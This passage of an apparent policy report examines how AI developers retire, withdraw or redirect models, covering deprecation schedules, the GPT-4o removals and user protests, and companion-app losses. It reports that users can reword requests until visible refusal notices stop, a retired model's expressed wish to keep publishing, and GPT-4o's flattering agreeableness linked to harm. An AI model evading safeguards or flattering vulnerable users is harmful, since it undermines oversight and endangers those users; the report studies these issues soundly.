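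Researchers complained within hours that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could do. Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the restriction visible. It said that, starting that week, it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give a reason for any refusal through the API, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. The restriction stayed in place, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

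Google acted even faster in the summer of 2026, withdrawing an AI feature from Google Earth after one day, according to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026).

The three cases with a detailed public record compare as follows:

| Measure | GPT-4o update | Muse Image account references | Fable 5 hidden limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two days from decision to expected completion | Just over three days from launch to removal | Reversal announced a day after launch, with changes starting that week |
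| Completeness | Update removed from ChatGPT, GPT-4o kept | One function removed, model kept | Secrecy ended, restriction kept |
| Disruption | Small, because an earlier version took over | Small, because users could still supply their own photos | Small, because the limits affected few requests |
| Developer's willingness | Voluntary, after complaints | Voluntary, after complaints | Voluntary, after complaints |
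| Whether it lasted | OpenAI worked on new fixes instead of restoring the update | Meta discontinued the function | Anthropic set no end date |

The times are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's is measured from its decision, but Meta and Anthropic have not published when they made theirs, so their figures include the time they spent deciding. Meta might have disabled the function within minutes of deciding to.

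All three companies kept the model running and removed something that had been available to users for less than a week. This supports the prediction that developers prefer partial measures, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle the loss of a whole model. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica are closer to that case because the companies withdrew them completely, but both were very new.

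Anthropic's decision to make the limits visible was fairer to honest researchers, but it probably also helped anyone trying to get around them, because a user who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic accepted that drawback within a day of the first complaints, although it expected the limits to affect only about three requests in 10,000. A developer that withdrew a popular model for safety reasons would hear from far more of its customers and face more pressure to reverse the decision.

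## Scheduled retirements: what the deprecation records show

Emergency rollbacks are rare, but developers routinely retire models. Anthropic retired 20 model versions between November 2024 and November 2026. OpenAI scheduled 29 of its older models to shut down on the same day, 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* list, which goes back to 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish when they announced each retirement, when it takes effect and which model they recommend instead. These lists cover many more withdrawals than the few emergencies on record, including withdrawals of models that customers had used for years.

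### Twelve retirements

The twelve models below include flagships, previews and several of the latest retirements, so they show the range of practice better than they show the average. For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the release date is the one in the snapshot's name, which can be a few days before the public launch. Most release dates for Google models come from the company's *Gemini deprecations*. Retirements dated 11 December 2026 or later are still only planned.

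| Model | Release | Notice | Retirement | Lifetime (months) | Notice (days) | Named replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 Jun 2023 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40.3 | 184 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 4.5 | 91 | GPT-4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21.0 | 92 | GPT-6 Luna |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 19.8 | 183 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
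| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16.1 | 183 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22.2 | 189 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13.0 | 62 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14.0 | 61 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 15.8 | 103 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
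| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 (planned redirect) | 17.5 | 29 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 26 Feb 2026 | 9 Mar 2026 | 3.6 | 11 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 (redirect) | 1.8 | 0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The median lifetime in this table is 16 months and the median notice period is three months. Two of the three shortest-lived models were previews, early versions offered before a model is ready for general use. The third, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was a finished product. Google released it in August 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later, although its introductory price was meant to last until the end of December.

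Anthropic's schedule has become the most regular of the three. Each Opus or Sonnet model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5 has a retirement date 12 to 15 months after the date in its name. A business that builds on one of these models can expect to switch models about once a year.

Developers update their recommendations, so some replacements in the last column differ from the ones customers first heard about. Anthropic now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 4, but it released Sonnet 5.5 more than three months after Sonnet 4 was retired. OpenAI was directing GPT-5 users to GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and to GPT-6.1 Sol by November. Customers who tested the first suggestion promptly may have found that the recommendation had changed before the deadline.

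A replacement can also be short-lived. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.5 preview and is now being phased out itself. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash 13 days before it shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, then deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026. A customer who followed Google's advice in June would have had to consider switching again about four months later.

The lists give the dates that developers announced, and nobody has published measurements of when requests actually stopped working. They also leave out suspensions. Anthropic's list shows Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as ordinary active models and doesn't mention the order that took them offline in June 2026. Where OpenAI gives a reason for retiring a model, the reason is reliability, falling use or a simpler choice for customers, and none of its entries cites a safety problem.

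### How much notice developers promise

Anthropic used to promise much more notice before retiring a model than it does now. In autumn 2024, it guaranteed each new model for at least a year from launch and gave customers at least six months' notice of retirement. The Claude 1 family got only 60 days because few customers still used it. Anthropic now promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model. It still publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each model, usually a year after launch, but it now calls these dates "tentative" rather than guaranteed.

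Anthropic appears to have shortened its notice periods in the second half of 2025. On 30 June 2025 it gave users of Claude Opus 3 more than six months' notice. Six weeks later, it gave users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 76 days. Every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice, which is at or just above the minimum.

Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but the cost of keeping old models running is a likely reason. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company wrote that this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Judging by the dates in its list, Anthropic released about 15 models between February and November 2026. If it had given six months' notice before retiring each predecessor, it would have had to run many more models at once.

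OpenAI's minimum notice before retirement is six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for programming. Previews may get much less, and OpenAI gives two weeks as an example. It advises businesses not to rely on previews for critical work unless they can switch quickly.

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI moved image generators from the six-month notice group to the three-month group. In June it had given users of its older image models six months' notice, but on 10 November it gave users of GPT Image 2 three months' notice.

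OpenAI does not always keep to its own minimum notice period. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o, although none of them is a preview or appears to be a specialised variant. OpenAI did not say whether it was relying on the policy's exception for safety or compliance concerns. The August version of the policy promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but the November version omits that sentence.

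Google's promises are looser. For the Gemini API, its service for individual developers and smaller companies, Google publishes the earliest date it might shut down a model and says it will announce the exact date in advance, but it sets no minimum notice period. The API's changelog has no warning about Gemini 3.7 Flash before the day the redirection began. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *model versions* gave a more detailed rule for the company's enterprise platform. Google would announce a model's retirement date once the next stable version was out, and would stop accepting new users a month before that date.

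Providers often make retirement easier by first closing a model to new users, which keeps more people from coming to depend on it. OpenAI did this with several early models. From June 2024, for example, only existing users could use a version of GPT-4 that handled long documents, and they kept access for another year. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, but said the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 days later.

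Anthropic cut its minimum notice period by two-thirds, to two months, and continued to retire flagship models on schedule. This suggests two months is enough for many customers to switch models, although the deprecation lists don't record how many missed the deadline or had to rush.

### Failed and redirected requests

Once OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, ordinary requests for it fail. The insurer that summarised claims letters with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have stopped getting summaries when the model retired, unless its programmers had written a fallback. The failure would at least have been obvious, and the insurer could have chosen and tested a new model before using it.

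Google has used both methods. It shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash outright in June 2026, but it redirects requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It planned to start redirecting requests for the Gemini 2.5 models on 1 December, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, which collects software companies' announcements. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both charged at the new model's prices.

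If the insurer had used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successful redirection would have meant that it still received summaries, but from a different model. The new summaries might have been better, but they might also have left out a detail that the old model reliably included, and the insurer's staff might not have noticed for weeks. The insurer's bill could have changed too.

Requests that Google redirects from Gemini 2.5 to its replacements can still fail, because the models differ in ways that Google warned could break existing software. The new models use a different setting to control how much they reason before answering, and they no longer let customers write the opening words of a reply. They also have stricter rules for exchanging information with outside tools.

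Redirection works better the closer the replacement is to the original. In November 2026 Google redirected requests for a preview of one of its embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare, to the finished version. The two versions had the same format and price, and their numbers were compatible, so customers only had to change the model name. Google's larger models are less interchangeable than these two versions.

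The two methods end access to a dangerous model equally well, because neither lets an ordinary request reach the old weights. Redirection would disrupt honest users less, which could make an emergency withdrawal easier to accept. But it would also send malicious users to the replacement, so the developer would first have to test whether that model had the same dangerous ability.

### Different dates on different platforms

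Some cloud companies set their own retirement dates for Claude models. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but it tells those who use a cloud platform to check which date applies to them.

A single company can retire the same model on two schedules. Google offers Gemini through the Gemini API and through its enterprise platform on Google Cloud, formerly called Vertex AI. Google shut down an embedding model, text-embedding-004, on the Gemini API on 14 January 2026. In May, Google Cloud still listed it as a current model, with a retirement date of 1 April 2027, almost 15 months after the Gemini API shutdown.

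The same thing happened with newer models. Google began redirecting Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026. Eleven days later, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models that enterprise customers could fine-tune. In mid-November, Google added both models to a new discounted service.

Differences in retirement dates between platforms can confuse customers. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user pointed out that the Gemini API showed no shutdown date for that model while the enterprise platform gave 20 October 2026, and asked whether the difference was a mistake or a policy. Anyone checking that a company had obeyed an order to withdraw a model would have to ask the same question about every platform that offers it.

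A recommended replacement may also be unusable for customers who must process data in a particular country. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a family wellness app that had to process its Canadian users' data in Canada. Google had told the company to expect a change to Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2026, but the recommended replacements ran only on global, American or European endpoints, so the company could not use them for this data. Gemini 3.8 Flash became available in Canada on 9 November, about three weeks after the date in Google's email.

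Fine-tuned models have sometimes stayed available after their base models were retired. When OpenAI scheduled a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in September 2024, it told customers that the versions they had fine-tuned would not be affected. It set no removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo until April 2026, when it chose 23 October of that year. Some customers may therefore have used their fine-tuned versions for two years after the base model was retired. Under OpenAI's current rule, a base model and its fine-tuned versions are shut down on the same day.

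Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only partly, so a fine-tuned version can keep a dangerous ability of the original. A shutdown order that named only the original model might leave these versions running. Removing them is harder on customers, though, because no other company has the same fine-tuned model. When OpenAI closed its first fine-tuning system in January 2024, customers had to train new versions on different models.

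### Retired models that still run

Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but never fully withdrew it. Paid subscribers to the Claude app can still choose the model, and others can apply for API access, which Anthropic said it would grant generously.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were attached to it and considered it unusually sensitive and playful. Anthropic is also unsure whether its models have interests that deserve moral consideration. Before retiring Opus 3, it held a "retirement interview", a structured conversation with the model about its deployment and preferences. The model's answers included a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic set up a newsletter for the model's essays, which staff review and post. Anthropic treats these steps as an experiment and has not promised the same for other models.

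The exception shows that a company can retire a model without shutting it down. Requests from most API customers fail, as they would for any other retired model, but Anthropic still runs the model on its servers. Anthropic also keeps the weights of its other retired models, so it could restore them without new training if it had enough free computing capacity and software that could still run them.

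Preserving retired models helps safety research. Scientists can't repeat an experiment on a model that nobody can run, and Anthropic lists the loss of comparative studies among the disadvantages of retirement. If a model caused serious harm, investigators would also want to examine the version that caused it. But a stored model can leak or return to service, so a government that wanted to remove a danger permanently could not rely on retirement alone.

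### Postponed retirements

Developers often miss or move their own retirement dates. In June 2023 OpenAI said it would retire the first version of GPT-4 in June 2024 at the earliest. It shut that version down on 26 March 2026, 21 months after the earliest date.

Google moved the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro several times. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed it as 17 June 2026. *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro* complained that the newer models were still previews, leaving businesses with no stable replacement. On 2 April 2026, Google changed the date to 16 October, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. Google didn't say why, so the complaint and the delay may be unrelated. In November, after the October date had passed, Google announced the December redirection for the Gemini API.

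Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google Cloud by about four months. It also postponed the retirement of an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on the same platform from October 2026 to March 2027.

The shortest notice in OpenAI's list of retirements was for Codex, a family of models that wrote code. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down four Codex models three days later. But a July 2023 announcement lists one of them, `code-davinci-002`, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024, which suggests that OpenAI kept it available to at least some users for nine more months. The list doesn't explain the change or say who kept access, so it is weak evidence that protests from developers or researchers caused a reversal.

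OpenAI's records contain other contradictions. They give two shutdown dates, seven months apart, for a preview of GPT-4 from November 2023. In August 2026 OpenAI listed a speech model as shut down in July, but in November it listed the same model as deprecated and still working until January 2027. These may be clerical errors, but a regulator would still need its own test, such as sending requests to the model, to check whether a company had withdrawn it.

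Postponing a retirement uses some of the developer's computing capacity, but it spares customers trouble, and developers rarely have a reason to refuse. They would have one if the model were dangerous. The habit of extending deadlines suggests that a company that set a distant date for withdrawing a model for safety reasons would come under pressure to postpone it, and that customers might delay their preparations in the hope that it would.

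### Removals without notice or a replacement

Most scheduled retirements are so uneventful that they leave little record beyond a line in a list. In these cases, the developer planned the retirement, told customers in advance, and named a replacement model. The few cases that lacked one of these steps give some idea of what an emergency would be like.

In 2026, apparently by mistake, Google cut developers off from Gemini 2.5 Flash without warning, several months before the model's earliest shutdown date. They began to receive an error message that the model was no longer available. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's forum, one developer wrote that their application was completely offline and another reported a "massive production outage". A student whose thesis depended on the model asked what to do. Some users had the same problem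 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Then the models started working again. One user guessed that Google had disabled the wrong model. Google gave no explanation in the thread, and the users' accounts don't establish how long the failure lasted or how many customers it affected. Google had already announced the models' retirement, and newer Gemini models were available throughout. Customers still lost their service immediately, because a replacement helps only those who have already connected their software to it.

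In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove its video generator, Sora 2, and the model's interface in September. Customers had six months to prepare, but OpenAI, which normally recommends a replacement in its list of retirements, left that entry blank. Customers would have had to switch to a competitor or drop the feature. Their position is closer to that of customers whose developer must withdraw its most capable model and has nothing comparable to offer.

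An emergency order could remove all three conditions at once. It would come at a time that neither the developer nor its customers had chosen, might give hours of notice instead of months, and could cover the models that customers would otherwise switch to. Retirement schedules are good evidence that developers can remove a model that thousands of businesses use, and they do so every few months. These retirements cause little disruption partly because customers do much of the work beforehand. Under an emergency order, customers would have to do that work afterwards, while their software was failing.

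## User resistance: the removal, return and final retirement of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from its launch on 13 May 2024 until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Only ChatGPT's original model had been the default for longer. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. The company removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and did not reverse the decision. The case is a good test of the prediction that removing a model becomes harder as it ages and its users grow attached to it.

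### Two removals

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without warning, taking it away from most users as soon as it released GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, it asked the old model to write its own eulogy. Within hours, thousands of people had posted complaints and petitions, many under the hashtag #keep4o, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Sam Altman acknowledged the complaints within days, and OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying users. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever decided to retire GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

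Subscribers soon found that they could not always use the model they had chosen. On 27 September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional. OpenAI had in effect withdrawn GPT-4o from some of the conversations in which it was most likely to do harm, which were also the ones that mattered most to users who relied on it for comfort.

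On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other models. In the notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. By then, newer models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice. Later that year it gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, according to its *Model release notes*. Altman had promised GPT-4o's users plenty of notice, and the company did not say why they got less than users of the other two models.

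The API followed a different schedule. On 17 February OpenAI removed `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the alias for the version that ChatGPT had used. In March 2025 it had said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, but Wu found no snapshot newer than the one from November 2024. Programmers could therefore still use GPT-4o after February, but only in older versions that behaved somewhat differently from the ChatGPT version.

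Business and education customers kept GPT-4o longer, until 3 April, in their custom GPTs (chatbots that customers set up inside ChatGPT with their own instructions), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The oldest API snapshot remained available until 23 October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would retire two more versions in three months.

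| Way of reaching GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT accounts | August 2025 |
| Paid ChatGPT subscriptions | 13 February 2026, after a gap of some days in August 2025 |
| API alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API snapshot of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| Two other API versions | January 2027 (planned) |

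The withdrawal takes 17 months from the first removal to the last planned one. A regulator that wanted GPT-4o gone would have found it still running eight months after 13 February, the date most news reports treated as its end.

### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected the English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes. In 33% of the posts, the writer treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and in 22.5% as a companion. Some users had named their chatbot. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," meaning that the companion could not be moved to another model.

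Other protesters, in about 13% of posts, described GPT-4o as part of their work or daily tasks. They had learned the model's quirks and built their routines around its answers, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

The percentages describe posts, so they don't show how common these feelings were among users in general. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten themes. People who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai also warns that people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief. The sample is still a good guide to why committed users protested.

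Lai then tested whether the way OpenAI removed the model had made the protest worse. Among posts that used words of compulsion, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, against 15% of posts with milder complaints about choice or none. Language of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern, so the difference isn't simply that angrier people used more dramatic words of every kind. Lai treats the result as suggestive. Only 31 posts used words of compulsion, and Lai's word lists missed most of the complaints about lost choice that human readers found.

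Wu's study covers a longer period and many more people, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort them. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

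Distrust of OpenAI was the most common subject overall, at 15% of the posts that Wu could interpret. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon had added to that distrust in November 2025 by calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoping that it would die soon.

Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Wu concludes that protesters were disputing whether anything could replace GPT-4o and had little interest in how to switch. That is probably true of the people who kept posting, but users who found a satisfactory alternative would have stopped using the hashtag, so the sample overstates how many people considered the model irreplaceable.

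Users reacted similarly in several countries. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English responses, includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese user who, on Valentine's Day 2026, the day after the retirement, posted a video of herself reading a farewell letter to her virtual husband.

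### How many people still used GPT-4o

OpenAI did not say how many users its 0.1% figure was based on. Fortune (2026) assumed 100 million daily users and arrived at about 100,000 people. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* reached the same number by assuming 100 million weekly users. That user count is much too low, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025).

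Fortune's assumption is also too low if the October figure is right. Everyone who counts as a weekly user opens ChatGPT on at least one day of the week. Even if all 800 million people used it on only one day each, the average day would have:

800 million ÷ 7 ≈ 114 million users

That is the minimum. The maximum is 800 million, if every weekly user used ChatGPT every day. So if OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users, between 114,000 and 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on a typical day. If it meant 0.1% of weekly users, the number is 800,000. The words "each day" in the notice suggest daily users, and since many people use ChatGPT more than once a week, a few hundred thousand is a reasonable guess. Any growth in ChatGPT's audience between October and January would raise that estimate.

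The percentage also understates how popular the model was with people who could choose it. Free users had lost GPT-4o in August, so they were presumably counted in the total but could not be among the 0.1%. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, then 2% of subscribers would have chosen GPT-4o each day. Subscribers also had to select it from a menu, because it was no longer the default. People who used it only occasionally would also have missed it when it was retired.

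More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026). If all of them used the model daily, they made up between 3% and 18% of its daily users. But anyone could sign, so some may have been former users or sympathisers.

These numbers are far smaller than those in the hypothetical comparison of two models, which assumed that 15% of an established model's users would have no adequate substitute. If everyone who still chose GPT-4o in January 2026 had no adequate substitute, the share was 0.1%. OpenAI had reduced it over six months by making GPT-5 the default, restricting GPT-4o to subscribers and making its newer models warmer. Nobody knows what the share was in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then the default model, overnight. The comparison also put the loss to each user without a substitute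 at $2 a day, which may be far too low for someone who thought of the model as a spouse.

### Earlier losses of AI companions

Researchers had already studied people who lost a chatbot, mostly users of companion apps, whose makers sell them as friends or partners. In 2023 the owner of Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, abruptly removed erotic role-play. Many users regarded the change as their companion's death, Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues found in a study that Lai summarises. These users were grieving over a change in behaviour while the app stayed open, so a developer can provoke this reaction with a new filter or an update as well as with a retirement.

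Another app, Soulmate, did shut down. Jaime Banks, who studied its users, found they described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death, depending on what they thought their companion was. People who saw it as an idea or a body of data sometimes tried to recreate it on another service. Those who thought it belonged to the app believed it had died.

Lai argues that GPT-4o's most attached users took the second view. In their minds, their companion existed only on OpenAI's model, so they could not take it to another company and could only press OpenAI to restore it. But Eastern Eye reported that one woman, Rae, moved her companion to a platform she had built herself. She found it different, as if someone had come back from a long trip.

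Attachment takes time to develop. Wu reports that when Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks, they found that relationships generally grew gradually through repeated conversations, although people differed widely. This helps explain why so few users missed the sycophantic update of April 2025 after it was withdrawn.

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, also reports that some users responded with grief after their AI companions received a personality update. But studies of grief naturally focus on people who have lost something, and companion users in general may be less involved. In a survey described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive? How AI companions affect our mental health*, only 15% of users logged on every day, and more than 90% reported sessions of under an hour.

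A much larger companion service, Character.ai, seemed at risk of closing in autumn 2026. It lets people create chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or romantic partners, and it had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The company said it would wind the platform down if nobody made an acceptable offer. Meanwhile, the chatbots kept running, subscriptions stayed active and users could export their data, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

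Seven weeks later, on 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was the winning bidder for its app, brand and models, and that the platform would continue under its new owner (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash price was $24.7 million, about three months of Character.ai's losses, based on figures in CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A Delaware court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 December.

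*Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) reports that existing adult users will keep their accounts under the deal, but the buyer will not take over minors' accounts or data. State attorneys general had objected to the sale of user data, including children's chat records.

Because the service continued, the bankruptcy doesn't show how 20 million people would react to losing their chatbots, but it is evidence that a companion can nearly disappear just because its maker runs out of money. Users had several weeks to save their conversations, which is more time than GPT-4o's subscribers had in 2026, though these records can't reproduce the model that wrote the companion's replies.

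### A support for some users and a danger to others

Many of the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o said it helped them cope. In sd-research's *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, 236 of 362 users with disabilities or health conditions (65%) described the model as a significant or essential aid. Ursie Hart, who has ADHD, told reporters that her AI companion had helped her with routines and been a friend during a difficult period. In a post reproduced in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a neurodivergent user wrote that they valued a space "that adapts to your brain, not the other way around".

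Before the February retirement, the Guardian cited a survey of users in which 64% expected a significant or severe effect on their mental health. Nobody appears to have surveyed them after the retirement to see whether they were right. People who dread losing a model are also more likely than others to answer a survey about it, so the figure can't be generalized to all GPT-4o users, let alone all ChatGPT users.

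The accessibility survey has the same weakness. People who relied more on GPT-4o reported better lives, but a single survey can't show that the model was the reason. sd-research also compares the size of the benefit with that of antidepressants, which goes well beyond its evidence. Still, some respondents probably lost something useful, and people with few other sources of support would have found it hardest to replace.

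Families of people who died see GPT-4o very differently, and according to Small, OpenAI faces several wrongful death lawsuits that mention the model. The lawsuits concern the same agreeable manner that other users found comforting. A chatbot that never judges may help an anxious person through a bad evening, but it may also agree with someone who is losing touch with reality. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, expected some users to grieve but hoped the removal would reduce harm.

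OpenAI had come to a similar view of the risk. With advice from 170 mental health experts, it searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of psychosis, mania and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. It listed lower emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that researchers at MIT also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

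This makes a substitute hard to find. A developer usually fixes a fault and keeps what users liked, but the warmth that users wanted back in GPT-4o was closely tied to the agreeableness that OpenAI wanted to reduce. A replacement agreeable enough to satisfy the most attached users would therefore keep the danger. OpenAI tried to compromise with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, but the February protests suggest that many of these users were not satisfied.

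No study has weighed the benefits of GPT-4o against the harm it did. The nearest thing to a controlled test is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied ordinary users. It randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they started again. They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked others for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI.

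Losing a chatbot for two weeks doesn't seem to isolate the average user and may make them less isolated. But 84% of the participants in the experiment used AI mainly for productivity. All of them had agreed to stop and knew when they could start again, unlike someone who loses a companion permanently and against their will. The results are evidence against the idea that withdrawal would hurt most people's social lives, but they don't discredit the testimony of the minority who grieved.

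### What the protest achieved

Subscribers gained about six more months with GPT-4o, which was unavailable to them for only the first few of the 190 days between its two removals. OpenAI says their feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to offer more control over ChatGPT's tone. This is the company's own account, but the new settings exist and address one of the main complaints. Free users gained less because they never got GPT-4o back.

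The second protest was larger but failed. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement and stayed high for some time. But OpenAI's position had changed since August, when it disrupted everyone who used the default model just as it was trying to win attention for GPT-5. By February, few people used GPT-4o, newer models had taken on some of its manner, and the lawsuits gave the company another reason to retire it. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, according to Small. OpenAI has not published how many, but a few hundred thousand customers would be a small loss to a service with hundreds of millions of users.

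OpenAI therefore succeeded by withdrawing GPT-4o in stages. It changed the default, limited access to subscribers, diverted sensitive conversations to other models and waited until use had fallen before removing the model. This fits the prediction that developers prefer partial measures. Others who want to retire a popular model with less resistance could also use this approach, though the users who remained at the end were probably the most attached to GPT-4o and had the most to lose.

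The same approach would be slow for a dangerous model. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it already knew that the model tended to flatter users, and reporters and families were documenting cases of serious harm. OpenAI may have prevented some of this harm by switching sensitive conversations to other models. But because of the protest, hundreds of thousands of people kept using GPT-4o for another half-year, and nobody has measured any harm it did them in that time.

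The campaign was still going in October 2026, when many users asked for GPT-4o's return during one of Altman's question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. On 7 October, a supporter who posts as BlueBeba made a new proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights under a suitable licence but keep its training data and methods secret. Under this plan, OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run the model. 量子位 reported that he compared the request to asking for a finished dish without the recipe.

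It would also no longer be able to withdraw GPT-4o or switch a vulnerable user's conversation to a safer model. Users who are attached to a hosted model can thus end up demanding a kind of release that makes withdrawal impossible.

### Whom users would blame for an ordered removal

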